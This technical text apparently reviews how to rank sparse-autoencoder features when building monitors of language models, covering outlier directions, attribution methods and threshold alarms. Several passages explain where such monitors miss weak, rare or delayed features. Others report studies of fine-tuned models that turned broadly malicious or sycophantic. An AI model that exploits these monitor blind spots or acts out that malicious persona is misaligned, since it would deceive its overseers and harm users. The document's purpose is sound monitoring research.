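The problem is concentrated at the top of the ranking. Over whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more likely to recur. This may explain why *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that stable features carry most of the signal relevant to reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually. Both findings can be true if the first fifty features, which are the ones a short list shows, are exceptions.

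### How features share the dominant direction

Suppose an activation is 100v, where v is a vector of length 1 along PC1. A single entry along v can rebuild it, but so can two entries that point partly to the side:

d₁ = 0.6v + 0.8u

d₂ = 0.6v − 0.8u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. At a strength of 83.3 each, the two entries contribute 50v + 66.7u and 50v − 66.7u. The u terms cancel, so the sum is 100v.

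Since u can be any such direction, infinitely many pairs work. All of them have zero error, so TopK training doesn't favor any of them. If a second run ends with a u at right angles to the first, its entries have a cosine of only 0.36 with d₁ and d₂, so they don't count as shared.

Ablation also exaggerates the importance of such entries. Removing d₁ leaves 50v − 66.7u, which is missing half of the dominant direction and contains a large amount of u that the original activation did not have. Delisle and Tan tested which of these errors matters more by removing only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, removing that part alone caused 88 to 100% of the average damage caused by removing the whole feature.

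They call these entries tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles recurred in another run, but the few features that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred every time.

A penalty on the sum of the activations discourages tiling, because the pair in the example needs a total strength of 166.7, while a single aligned entry needs 100. Adding the penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the shared portion of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. This is an advantage of the penalty, although it also shrinks weak features. But features moderately aligned with PC1 still filled 73% of the top 50, down from 94%, so the ranking became reproducible but not much more informative.

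### How reported accuracy hides the error

PC1 also distorts the usual measure of an SAE's accuracy, the share of variance it explains. Let w be PC1's share of the variance and U the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. The total is a weighted average:

U(total) = w × U(PC1) + (1 − w) × U(rest)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so U(PC1) is close to zero and the first term drops out. Dividing by U(total) and by 1 − w gives

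U(rest) / U(total) ≈ 1/(1 − w)

The reported error therefore understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of 1/(1 − w). For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. Its SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance. The unexplained 0.037%, multiplied by 890, is 33% of the variance outside PC1. The reported score can't show whether a weak feature is in that third.

This factor varies widely among public dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found median factors of only 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope, whose developers left extreme activations out of training, the factor was about 99 on all tokens and about 1.03 without the outliers. A builder should compute w on the tokens the monitor will process.

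### What follows for lists ranked by size

Delisle and Tan ranked features by the damage from ablating them rather than by activation size. They also tried two gradient-based rankings, which had the same problem. Under these two rankings, 12.5% and 7% of the top 50 features recurred in GPT-2, none recurred in Qwen-2.5-7B, and 16% and 31% recurred in Gemma 2 9B, where the ablation ranking had worked well. Changing the score therefore does not solve the problem. A gentler ablation, which replaces a feature's nonzero activations with other nonzero values of the same feature, raised the share that recurred to 83% in GPT-2 but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

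The most direct evidence about size-ranked lists comes from outlier tokens, which have unusually long activations. They made up between 1.4% and 2.9% of tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. At these tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features were aligned with PC1 (a squared cosine of at least 0.01), so a list of fifty would include at most about one unaligned feature, regardless of how the monitor sorted them. At ordinary tokens, about three active features were aligned in GPT-2, one in Pythia-1.4B and 27 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

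A second experiment used crosscoders, which are dictionaries that reconstruct two activations at once, such as those of the same model at two stages of training. Delisle and Tan ranked each feature by how much the squared reconstruction error rose without it. When the reconstruction is accurate, this rise is close to the feature's average squared activation, so the method nearly ranks features by size. Only 3 to 4% of the top 50 features recurred in another run.

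The study did not sort features by size at ordinary tokens, so it is an inference that aligned features also rank highest there. It is also an inference that they dominate lists pooled over a text, but this is plausible because a tile that reaches 500 at one token in 100 averages 5, and so ranks above a feature that stays at 4 throughout. There is no direct evidence for the J-lens, because the study covered only learned dictionaries. A J-lens monitor has no tiles, but a component of 1,000 along PC1 would add 10 to the raw score of any word whose direction has a cosine of 0.01 with PC1.

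A reader would not necessarily notice the problem from the features' labels. Delisle and Tan had one language model label the 100 most important GPT-2 features and another use the labels to predict where each feature was active. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, these labels scored 0.47, while labels for random features scored 0.75. When the two models swapped roles, the gap narrowed to 0.67 against 0.71.

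### Dropping outlier tokens

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. In GPT-2, ignoring it when ranking raised the shared portion of the top 50 from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. The table shows the share of variance PC1 explains with and without the first token, and how two other remedies changed the percentage of the top 50 that recurred.

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first token dropped | Top 50 shared, no remedy | Top 50 shared, aligned features excluded | Top 50 shared, PC1 removed before training |
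|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |

Dropping the first token solves most of the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but does little in Pythia and Qwen, which have outliers elsewhere. Even within one model, the location can depend on how the text begins. *House of Cards* (2024) found Mistral-7B's outlier at the first full stop, unless the text opened with a beginning-of-text token. Similarly, when Delisle and Tan omitted the beginning-of-text token for Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 still explained 91% of the variance after they dropped the first token.

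Finding outliers by the length of the activation is therefore safer than finding them by position. The monitor can skip any token whose activation is more than ten times as long as the median at that layer. The exact cutoff may not matter much, since cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median all removed about 0.8% of the tokens in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B.

The monitor then gives no readings at the skipped tokens. Sun and colleagues suggest that models store their constants at full stops and similar tokens because these tokens have little meaning of their own, so the loss may be small. The loss matters more when a monitor is used at punctuation, as in the J-lens experiment that took readings at the commas in a list of words.

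### Removing the dominant direction

A builder who can train a new SAE can take PC1 out of its input:

1. Subtract the average activation and compute PC1 from a sample. Delisle and Tan used 50,000 activations.
2. From each centred activation x, subtract its component along PC1, (v·x)v.
3. Train the SAE on what remains and rank its features.

If the reconstruction goes back into the model, the builder has to restore the average and the PC1 component, because the model depends on them. Replacing the PC1 component with its average raised the prediction loss of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.6 to 8.4.

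This bypass raised the shared portion of the top 50 to between 73% and 99.5% in all the models where important features had been less reproducible than average. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5% in the others. The monitor seems to lose little information about the text. On four text-classification datasets, probes trained on activations with and without PC1 differed in accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

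The benefit of removing PC1 depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% three layers later and 6% after the final normalisation. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where its share was 11%, the top features were already reproducible and removing PC1 didn't help. A monitor that reads several layers should correct each layer separately and rank features within each layer before combining the lists.

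For an existing SAE, the builder can exclude the aligned features from the ranking instead of retraining. In Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, this removed 0.7 to 3.9% of the features in use, and the result was about as reproducible as with retraining.

The remaining features were also more useful for changing the model's behaviour. The researchers picked five of the top 50 features and edited their activations to try to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original top 50, but it worked in 32% of cases after the exclusion. The rate rose from zero to 9% in GPT-2 and from zero to 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

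Excluding features aligned with PC1 doesn't bring back features that TopK has already set to zero. At an outlier token, nearly all the active features are aligned with PC1, so exclusion leaves almost nothing to list. It can also remove unrelated features. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, about 0.6% of random directions would be close enough to PC1 to be excluded, and a feature that someone wants to monitor could be among them.

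### Standardising each feature

Even without the outliers, features have different typical sizes. To correct for this, the monitor can express each reading in standard deviations from the feature's own average over a reference set of ordinary text:

z = (activation − mean) / standard deviation

| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Reading | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 55 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5 |

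A's raw activation is fifty times as large as B's, but B ranks first after standardising because only B's reading is unusual. *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)* (2019) computed scores of this kind for a network's hidden units by comparing each unit's activation with its mean and standard deviation for every class. Delisle and Tan did not test standardising on SAE features, so its effect on their rankings is unknown.

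The correction has to be made separately for each feature. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) also uses standardised scores, but it takes the mean and standard deviation across all features, to put two comparisons between sets of prompts on the same scale before averaging them. This doesn't change the order of the features within one comparison, because every feature's score is standardised with the same mean and standard deviation. Dividing an activation by its length makes tokens comparable but, like the J-lens's rescaling, doesn't reorder the scores at any one token.

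Standardising gives rare features higher scores when they are active. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens, always at the same strength, its z-score when active is √((1 − p)/p), whatever that strength is. This gives 1 for a feature active on half of all tokens, 9.9 for one active on 1%, and 100 for one active on 0.01%. An outlier feature that appears only at the first token of each 100-token text would still score 9.9 whenever it is active. The monitor's builder should drop outlier tokens before standardising, or compare first tokens only with other first tokens.

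A rare feature's standard deviation is also hard to estimate. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, usually at strength 4. Its true mean is 0.004 and its true standard deviation is about 0.13. If the feature appears once in a reference set of 1,000 tokens, at an unusually low strength of 0.5, the estimated standard deviation is 0.016. A stray reading of 0.1 then gets a z-score of 6.3 instead of the correct 0.8, and the rare feature outranks feature B.

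There is also a 37% chance that the feature never appears in the reference set. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so any later activation gets an infinite score. In a dictionary of 30,000 such features, about 30 are active at each new token, and about 11 of those would have infinite scores, enough to fill a top-ten list with false alarms.

A larger reference set helps, but a feature active on one token in a million needs about ten million tokens to appear ten times. Many studies instead set a minimum number of activations. *BehaviorBox* ignores features with fewer than ten nonzero activations. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of slang, requires at least ten activations and activity on at least 5% of slang tokens when it tests features as slang detectors, because rare features would give unstable results. In a monitor, a minimum count removes every rare feature, including any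 the monitor is meant to catch. Listing rare features separately would keep them visible.

Another option is to add a small constant to every standard deviation. With a constant of 0.1, the stray reading drops from 6.3 to 0.9, while feature B keeps a score of 3.3 and stays first. The constant limits the scores of features with very small standard deviations, but someone has to choose it, and a large one brings back the original ranking by size.

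Weighting features by rarity is a milder correction. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) uses inverse document frequency, a method from text search that gives less weight to features that appear in many documents. In its example, a passage about the cost of living in the 1960s, an abstract feature for definitions dominated the ranking before weighting, and a feature for financial and social benchmarks around 1960 came first afterward. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often the weights help. The weight is usually the logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those containing the feature. A feature in one document out of 10,000 therefore gets about 13 times the weight of a feature in half of them, compared with the hundredfold difference in z above.

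The weights mainly affect features active on more than 10% of tokens, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls dense. As the title implies, these features can be meaningful, so a monitor that ranks them lower should still record them.

### Ranking by change from a baseline

To show what is different about one prompt or one version of a model, the monitor can rank features by how much they change from a baseline. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this to study why training GPT-4o on bad advice in a narrow field makes it behave maliciously elsewhere. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after the training, averaged each SAE feature's activation, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much the average increased.

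The researchers tested 1,000 candidates from this ranking by steering and identified the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, was tenth in the original ranking. A list of the ten largest increases would have included it, but only steering showed that it had a stronger effect than the nine above it. The study doesn't show where the feature would have ranked by raw activation.

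A ranking by increase leaves out features that the training weakened, such as one that normally leads the model to refuse. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) therefore looks at both increases and decreases. For feature k, it computes

Δₖ = average activation in the retrained model − average activation in the original model

and uses the result only to narrow the candidates before causal tests. Ranking by the size of Δₖ, ignoring its sign, puts both kinds of change in one list.

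Most features may not change after fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that only 7 to 27% of SAE features shifted, and that a small fraction of features accounted for most of the total shift. This shortens the list of candidates, but a weak feature with a small shift can still rank low. The clearest patterns were in the middle layers, while generic features of the prompt's structure dominated the early layers.

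A baseline prompt should differ from the original only in the property of interest. Differences in length are easy to overlook. If a feature averages 0.5 per token, its sum is 50 over a 100-token prompt and 60 over a 120-token one, even though the average is the same. For this reason, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its comparison of original and neutral prompts using averages instead of sums, and reached the same overall conclusions.

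Outliers cancel exactly at the first token if both prompts begin with the same token and run through the same model, because a language model computes that activation without using the rest of the text. They may not cancel if the prompts open differently or run through different versions of a model. Across 100 texts, the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. A difference of 141 is small relative to that average, but it would still be about 700 times the median entry of 0.2. The crosscoder trained on two stages of Pythia-1.4B had the same problem. Removing PC1 from both activations raised the shared portion of its top 50 from 3% to 93%.

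Subtracting a baseline also doesn't put features on the same scale. If the baseline readings of A and B are their means, A rises by 5 and B by 1, so A still ranks first. The builder can fix this by dividing each feature's change by the standard deviation of its changes between pairs of neutral prompts. Estimating that standard deviation again requires enough data on rare features.

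## Ranking features by their effect on the output

A standardised activation shows how unusual a reading is, but an unusual feature may have no effect on the model's output. A monitor can instead take one output, such as an answer's score, and rank features by how much each contributes to it. In the running example, if the answer's score has a slope of 0.1 along s and 3 along w, the attributions are 1 and 6, so the weak feature ranks first.

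### The scores and what they cost

Let h be the activation, F(h) the chosen output, and x the strength of a feature with direction d. G is the gradient of F at h, so G·d is the output's slope along d.

| Score | Formula | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | x | one forward pass | How strongly is the feature present? |
| Ablation | F(h) − F(h − xd) | one further forward pass per feature | How much would the output drop without it? |
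| Gradient | G·d | one forward and one backward pass for all features | How fast would the output rise if someone added more of it? |
| Gradient times activation (attribution) | x(G·d) | the same | Roughly how much does it contribute now? |
| Integrated gradients | x times the average of G·d on the way from a baseline to h | m forward and m backward passes for all features | What is its share of the total change from the baseline? |

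Written out, the integrated-gradients score is

(x − x′) × ∫₀¹ G(h′ + α(h − h′))·d dα

where h′ is the baseline activation and x′ is the feature's strength in it. In practice, a program averages the gradient over m evenly spaced points between h′ and h. If the features and the SAE's error together make up the whole activation, their scores add up to F(h) − F(h′). This property is called completeness.

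Ablation and attribution can also use a baseline other than zero. In mean ablation, the experimenter replaces the feature's activation x with its average x̄, and the attribution becomes (x − x̄)(G·d). A feature that is always active at about the same strength then gets a low score, however much the model depends on it.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) reports how long the gradient methods took on two models. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, scoring every layer for 50,000 images took 1.3 hours with a version of gradient times activation and 4.1 hours with ten-step integrated gradients. On Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, scoring a 128-token input took 0.7 seconds with the first method and 8 seconds with the second.

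Ablating features one at a time takes too much computation for a whole text. With 300 active features per token, it takes 300 extra runs for one token and 300,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use attribution to avoid this computation in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, since their SAE has about two million features.

They also explain that ranking by the gradient alone finds the features that could change the output most, which is useful for choosing what to steer with, but that these features may be inactive. They multiply the gradient by the activation to restrict the ranking to active features.

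### Errors carried over from the feature scores

An attribution is only as good as the strength that goes into it. For simplicity, Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the inner product of the activation with each feature's direction instead of the SAE encoder's output. With overlapping features, this brings back the cross-talk. Suppose the output in the running example also has a slope of 1 along r:

| Feature | True strength | Slope | Attribution from true strength | Raw score | Attribution from raw score |
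|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| r | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| w | 2 | 3 | 6 | −3 | −9 |

The true contributions add up to 7, which is the full effect of the activation under this linear output, while the raw ones add up to −2.1. In the raw contributions, the absent feature r appears to support the answer strongly, and w appears to oppose it. The −9 for w is correct as a prediction of the effect of projecting w out, because doing so adds 3w to the activation and raises the output by 9, but it is wrong as a measure of what w contributes. A builder should therefore separate overlapping features before multiplying by the gradient.

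Attribution can't restore a feature that the encoder has set to zero, since zero times any slope is zero. Gradient-trained SAEs address this by using the gradient to decide which features stay active. Attribution is also vulnerable to a dominant direction in the activations, which made gradient-based rankings unstable in the same models as ablation-based ones.

### Why activation patterns do not determine effects

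Many researchers look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which activations rise and fall with it across a set of prompts, then ablating or steering the best candidates. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that these correlations do not in general determine what ablating or steering a feature will do.

Suppose two features, a and b, always appear together at equal strength, and the output always equals that strength. The network could be computing a, b, or 3a − 2b. All three fit every observation, but removing one unit of a lowers the output by 1 in the first case, 0 in the second and 3 in the third. The general proof likewise takes a direction in which the observed activations never vary and adds a linear term along it to the function the network computes. The observations stay the same, but the effect of moving the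 activation in that direction can now take any value.

This happens easily in a small sample. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most eleven prompts with the same answer and length, so the activations in a group varied in at most ten directions out of hundreds or thousands. For a typical feature, over 99.9% of the length of a steering change lay outside those directions. A large and varied collection of text would cover many more directions, which weakens the argument, but features that always occur together would still be inseparable. The gradient avoids the problem because it is computed from the network's weights.

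The experiments covered four language models, each with one SAE, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, completing antonyms and adding numbers. For each candidate feature, the researchers fitted a linear probe that predicted the log-probability of the correct answer from the feature's raw score at the last token. They predicted the effect of ablating the feature in two ways, from the probe's slope and from the gradient, and then ablated it. The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign, counting only ablations that had any effect, and how well it correlated with the actual change within a task.

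| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe does worse than chance because the study counts a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there, and many features were active only at earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over all positions almost never predicted zero, but their sign still disagreed with the attribution in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the model. The probe's design therefore explains only part of the gap in the table. On the Gemma models, the gradient predicted the direction of the change much better than its size.

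Guo and colleagues divide the difference between the probe's prediction and the attribution into three parts. The first arises because the probe fits a single slope across prompts, while the network's slope varies between activations. The second comes from everything else that changes with the feature in natural text but stays fixed during an intervention. The third arises in ablations, where the amount removed and the network's sensitivity can vary together.

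The third part matters for any monitor that averages over prompts. Suppose a feature has activation 4 and gradient 2 on one prompt, and activation 0 and gradient −2 on another. Its attributions are 8 and 0, which average 4, but its average activation times its average gradient is 0. In the study, multiplying the averages left out a larger part than it kept for 17 to 52% of the feature and task pairs. A monitor should therefore multiply activation by gradient on each prompt before averaging.

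One example compares two features of Gemma 2 9B on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the first removed a vector about four times as long as ablating the second did. Yet the first ablation raised the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353, while the second raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both changes closely. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

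They also selected sets of up to ten features per task on some of the prompts and ablated them on the rest. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than ablating those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by the probe's slope. This advantage held on every model after dividing by the length of the vectors removed. In 24 combinations, the attribution sets also had a larger effect than sets chosen by the difference in average activation between high-scoring and low-scoring prompts. In 23, they had a larger effect than sets from FDFI, a method that accounts for correlations between features, but that difference could be due to chance.

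Some of this advantage is built in, because the researchers chose the attribution sets for having the largest estimated effect on the same output. None of the competing rules ranked features by plain activation size, so the results don't show how many influential features a magnitude-ranked list would omit.

### Large changes and saturation

A gradient gives the slope at the current activation, but the slope can change as a feature is removed. If the output is x² and x is 2, the slope is 4 and the attribution (slope times activation) is 8, but removing the feature lowers the output by only 4. Using the slope at the midpoint, x = 1, gives the correct value of 2 × 2 = 4. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a similar result for patching, in which an experimenter replaces an activation with one from another run. Gradients from the midpoint of the change came closer to the real effect than gradients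 from the starting point. When the test set contained each replacement in both directions, starting-point gradients had about twice the error of midpoint gradients, with the opposite sign.

Saturation causes the opposite error. Suppose the output rises by 3 for each unit of w until w reaches 1, and then stays flat. At w = 2 the slope is zero, so the attribution is zero, although removing w would lower the output by 3. Integrated gradients average the slope along the path from w = 0 to w = 2. The slope is 3 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 1.5 and the attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also uses the rate at which the slope changes. This kind of correction fixes the x² example, but it can't detect saturation at w = 2, where that rate is also zero.

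Attention heads often saturate, meaning that they give nearly all their attention to one token and barely react to a small change. *AtP* (2024) found that gradient estimates missed many important queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient estimate only for the rest of the network greatly reduced the misses.

How much these errors matter depends on the size of the change. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with the effects of actually patching connections between model components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were too large by a factor of about two on average. But Guo and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between estimated and true effects for small steering changes along single SAE directions.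 When they steered with a feature's maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24% of the features that FDFI had selected, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, this share rose to between 65 and 74%.

The rankings also got worse as the changes grew. With changes of one standard deviation, attribution ranked the feature with the largest actual steering response first in all 28 combinations of model and task. It did so in 16 combinations at the maximum activation and in 5 at five times the maximum, where random choice would have succeeded in about 3.

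Removing a weakly active feature is a small change, so attribution's linear estimate should usually be more reliable for the features that a magnitude-ranked list omits than for those at its top. A builder can use attribution to shortlist features of all activation sizes, then ablate them, prioritizing those with large activations.

### Finding the features behind unwanted behaviour

The OpenAI study that found the "toxic persona" feature shortlisted features by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, also at OpenAI, point out that the features that change most may not cause the behaviour, and that the comparison requires a second, closely related model without the problem.

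Their alternative uses a single model. They sample two completions of the same prompt, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without, and compute each feature's attribution to each completion:

attribution = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the prediction loss on the completion. The minus sign is there because a lower loss means a more probable completion. The method averages the attributions over tokens, subtracts the good completion's average from the bad one's, and averages the differences over many pairs. The subtraction cancels anything that contributes equally to both completions.

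The first case study used 35 pairs of completions and a model that had begun to misbehave more broadly after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In both, the researchers compared the 100 features with the largest attribution difference to the 100 with the largest activation difference. They steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the results. More of the features chosen by attribution could increase or reduce the unwanted behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

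The same feature ranked first by attribution difference in both cases. It responds to dramatic, angry political writing. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list did.

This comparison bears more directly on a monitor than the one with probes, because the competing rule ranks features by a difference in size. However, attribution already includes the slope that governs the effect of steering at small strengths, so steering is an easier test for features chosen by attribution than measuring their contributions at natural strength would be. Attribution also needs completed answers and a way to sort them into good and bad, so it suits later investigation better than a monitor that must raise an alarm before the model answers.

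### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

An ordinary SAE learns which activations tend to occur together, whereas a monitor may need to know which components act together on the output. Melander and colleagues train an SAE for this purpose with a method they call CODEC:

1. Choose an output, usually the score of the class that the network ranks highest.
2. Compute the contribution of every hidden unit to it with integrated gradients, and add up the contributions over all positions in the image.
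3. Train an SAE to rebuild the table of contributions from a small number of patterns, called modes. Each mode is a group of channels that tend to act together.

At every layer of ResNet-50, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely tied to the "black widow" class, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left accuracy on other classes largely unchanged. Across the thousand classes, disabling a class took fewer removals when the channels were chosen from contribution modes than when they were chosen from an SAE trained on activations.

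The method gave a more surprising result on ViT-B, an image transformer. The researchers took the activation mode that best tracked a class and removed its most prominent channels from the residual stream. In the deeper half of the network, this reduced accuracy on other classes more than on that class. They conclude that the most active channels there represent the class but reduce the model's tendency to predict it, perhaps like inhibitory neurons, which can carry information about a visual feature and suppress the response to it.

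The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiment compared accuracy on two groups of images instead of checking whether the class's own score rose when the channels were removed. It was also small, with six trials per layer and ten images per class. But the "Turkish" example shows directly that a feature can oppose the answer it relates to, because removing the feature made the answer more probable. A list ranked by activation would include such a feature without showing that it opposes the answer, and a list of the highest signed attributions would omit it. Ranking by absolute attribution and printing the sign avoids both problems.

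Summing a channel's contributions over positions can hide its effects, because a channel that contributes +5 at one position and −5 at another has a total of zero. In the early layers of ResNet-50, channels with large positive contributions at some positions also had large negative ones at others. The researchers therefore also sum positive and negative contributions separately, but they build the modes in these experiments only from the positive ones. A monitor that copied this method unchanged would miss components that mainly suppress an output.

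### Backup pathways and learned importance

Ablation can give a low score to a component that a network uses if the network can still reach the same answer without it. For example, removing a whole attention or feed-forward layer from one block of ViT-B reduced performance by only about 10%, because the residual stream still carried information from earlier blocks.

Suppose two features, A and B, both have strength 1, and the output is their sum, limited to a maximum of 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so ablation gives both a score of zero. Small changes to either feature also leave the output at 1, so the gradient can miss both. Integrated gradients give each a score of 0.5, since the output rises only over the first half of the path from zero to the features' actual strengths. Removing both together lowers the output by 1. Testing every group of features this way is impossible,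 because even 300 active features form 44,850 pairs and far more larger groups.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes VPD, a method that decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations and tests many combinations of the resulting parts during training. VPD expresses each weight matrix as a sum of parts plus a small remainder. Each part reads the activation along one direction and writes along another. A second network, trained at the same time, gives every part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. Training pushes these values down while requiring that the model's predictions stay nearly the same when each part is scaled by any factor between its g and 1. A part with g = 0 can therefore be removed fully or partly, in any combination with others, while a part with g = 1 has to stay.

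VPD can't assign low importance to both A and B, because that would allow removing the two together. At least one must have high importance, though the other's can be low. When two parts cancel, VPD must assign high importance to both. For example, if one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output.

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of about 10,000 parts in use, an average of 205 had an importance above zero at any one token. The researchers distinguish importance from activation, which measures how strongly a part responds to its input. A part can respond strongly and still be unimportant, because the network may later suppress its effect.

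The importance values are still approximate. Keeping only the parts with an importance above zero raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. Training can't check every combination, so it tries random ones and searches for especially harmful ones. A test with 20 search steps changed the predictions moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but with 160 steps the divergence reached 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search wouldn't be desirable. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adds that importance defined by ablation isn't strictly causal, because the effect of removing one part depends on its interactions with the others. VPD is a promising way to define importance, but builders can't yet apply it to a large model.

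### Choosing the output

Apart from VPD, which compares the model's whole set of next-token predictions, these methods need someone to choose an output first, and each choice gives a different ranking. Common choices are the score of one answer, the difference between the scores of two answers, the log-probability of a whole completion, and the entropy of the predictions, which measures the model's uncertainty.

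Liu and Deng (2026) show in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that features of the same size can have very different effects on the same output. In several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they took 100 features whose directions point towards a coherent group of output words. They paired each with a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had no such group. Ablating the first feature in a pair changed the score of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating the second changed the score of that same word by a median of 0.02 to 0.13. Because each test measured only the first feature's top word, the second feature might have had a large effect elsewhere. For example, some features mainly influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, which a list of output words would not reveal.

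A feature may also affect only later replies. Suppose a user mentions a password early in a conversation. A feature that records it may contribute nothing to the next ten replies, then determine the eleventh, when someone asks for the password. Attribution to the current reply would rank this feature near the bottom until then. Measuring effects over a longer completion captures those that appear later in that completion, but not effects on replies to questions nobody has asked yet.

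The chosen output can also be a feature's own activation, which is then attributed to parts of the input. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, did this for CLIP, an image transformer. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but attribution traced it to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. When they added patches to a blank image in order of attribution, the features recovered their activation faster than when they added the most active patches first. At layer 22, the most active patches were misleading for about 14% of the 100 features they inspected by hand. The part of the input where a monitor finds the highest activation is therefore not always the part that caused it.

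### When size is the better first pass

Ranking features by activation size is still the better starting point when nobody knows which output to worry about. It needs only a forward pass and treats a feature the same way whether it affects the current answer, a later one or none. It therefore suits exploring an unfamiliar model and live monitoring, where a backward pass for every token and every possible output would take too much compute. It also doesn't assume that the output is linear.

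When there is a specific output to explain, such as a suspicious answer or a tool call, attribution is a better way to choose candidates than activation size. Ablating only the features with the largest activations takes little compute, but it misses any weakly active features that affect the output. A monitor with room for 50 features could list the 25 with the largest activations and the 25 with the largest absolute attributions, and its builder could then run ablations on the second group. In the running example, a report with one place for each ranking would contain both s and w.

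## Watching chosen features instead of the largest ones

A builder who already knows which property to look for doesn't need a ranking. The builder can pick features or directions in advance, give each a threshold, and have the monitor raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds its threshold. Fifty strong features at right angles to a weak one would push it out of a top-fifty list, but they don't affect its alarm. Differences of scale also stop mattering, because a feature whose scores are ten times as large gets a threshold ten times as high.

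Overlapping directions still cause errors. In the running example, the score along w depends so much on s that no single threshold works. Reading along w + 0.5s, which is at right angles to s, solves this:

| Activation | Score along w | Score along w + 0.5s |
|---|---|---|
| 10s | −5 | 0 |
| 2w | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10s + 2w | −3 | 1.5 |
| 5r | 0 | 1.5 |

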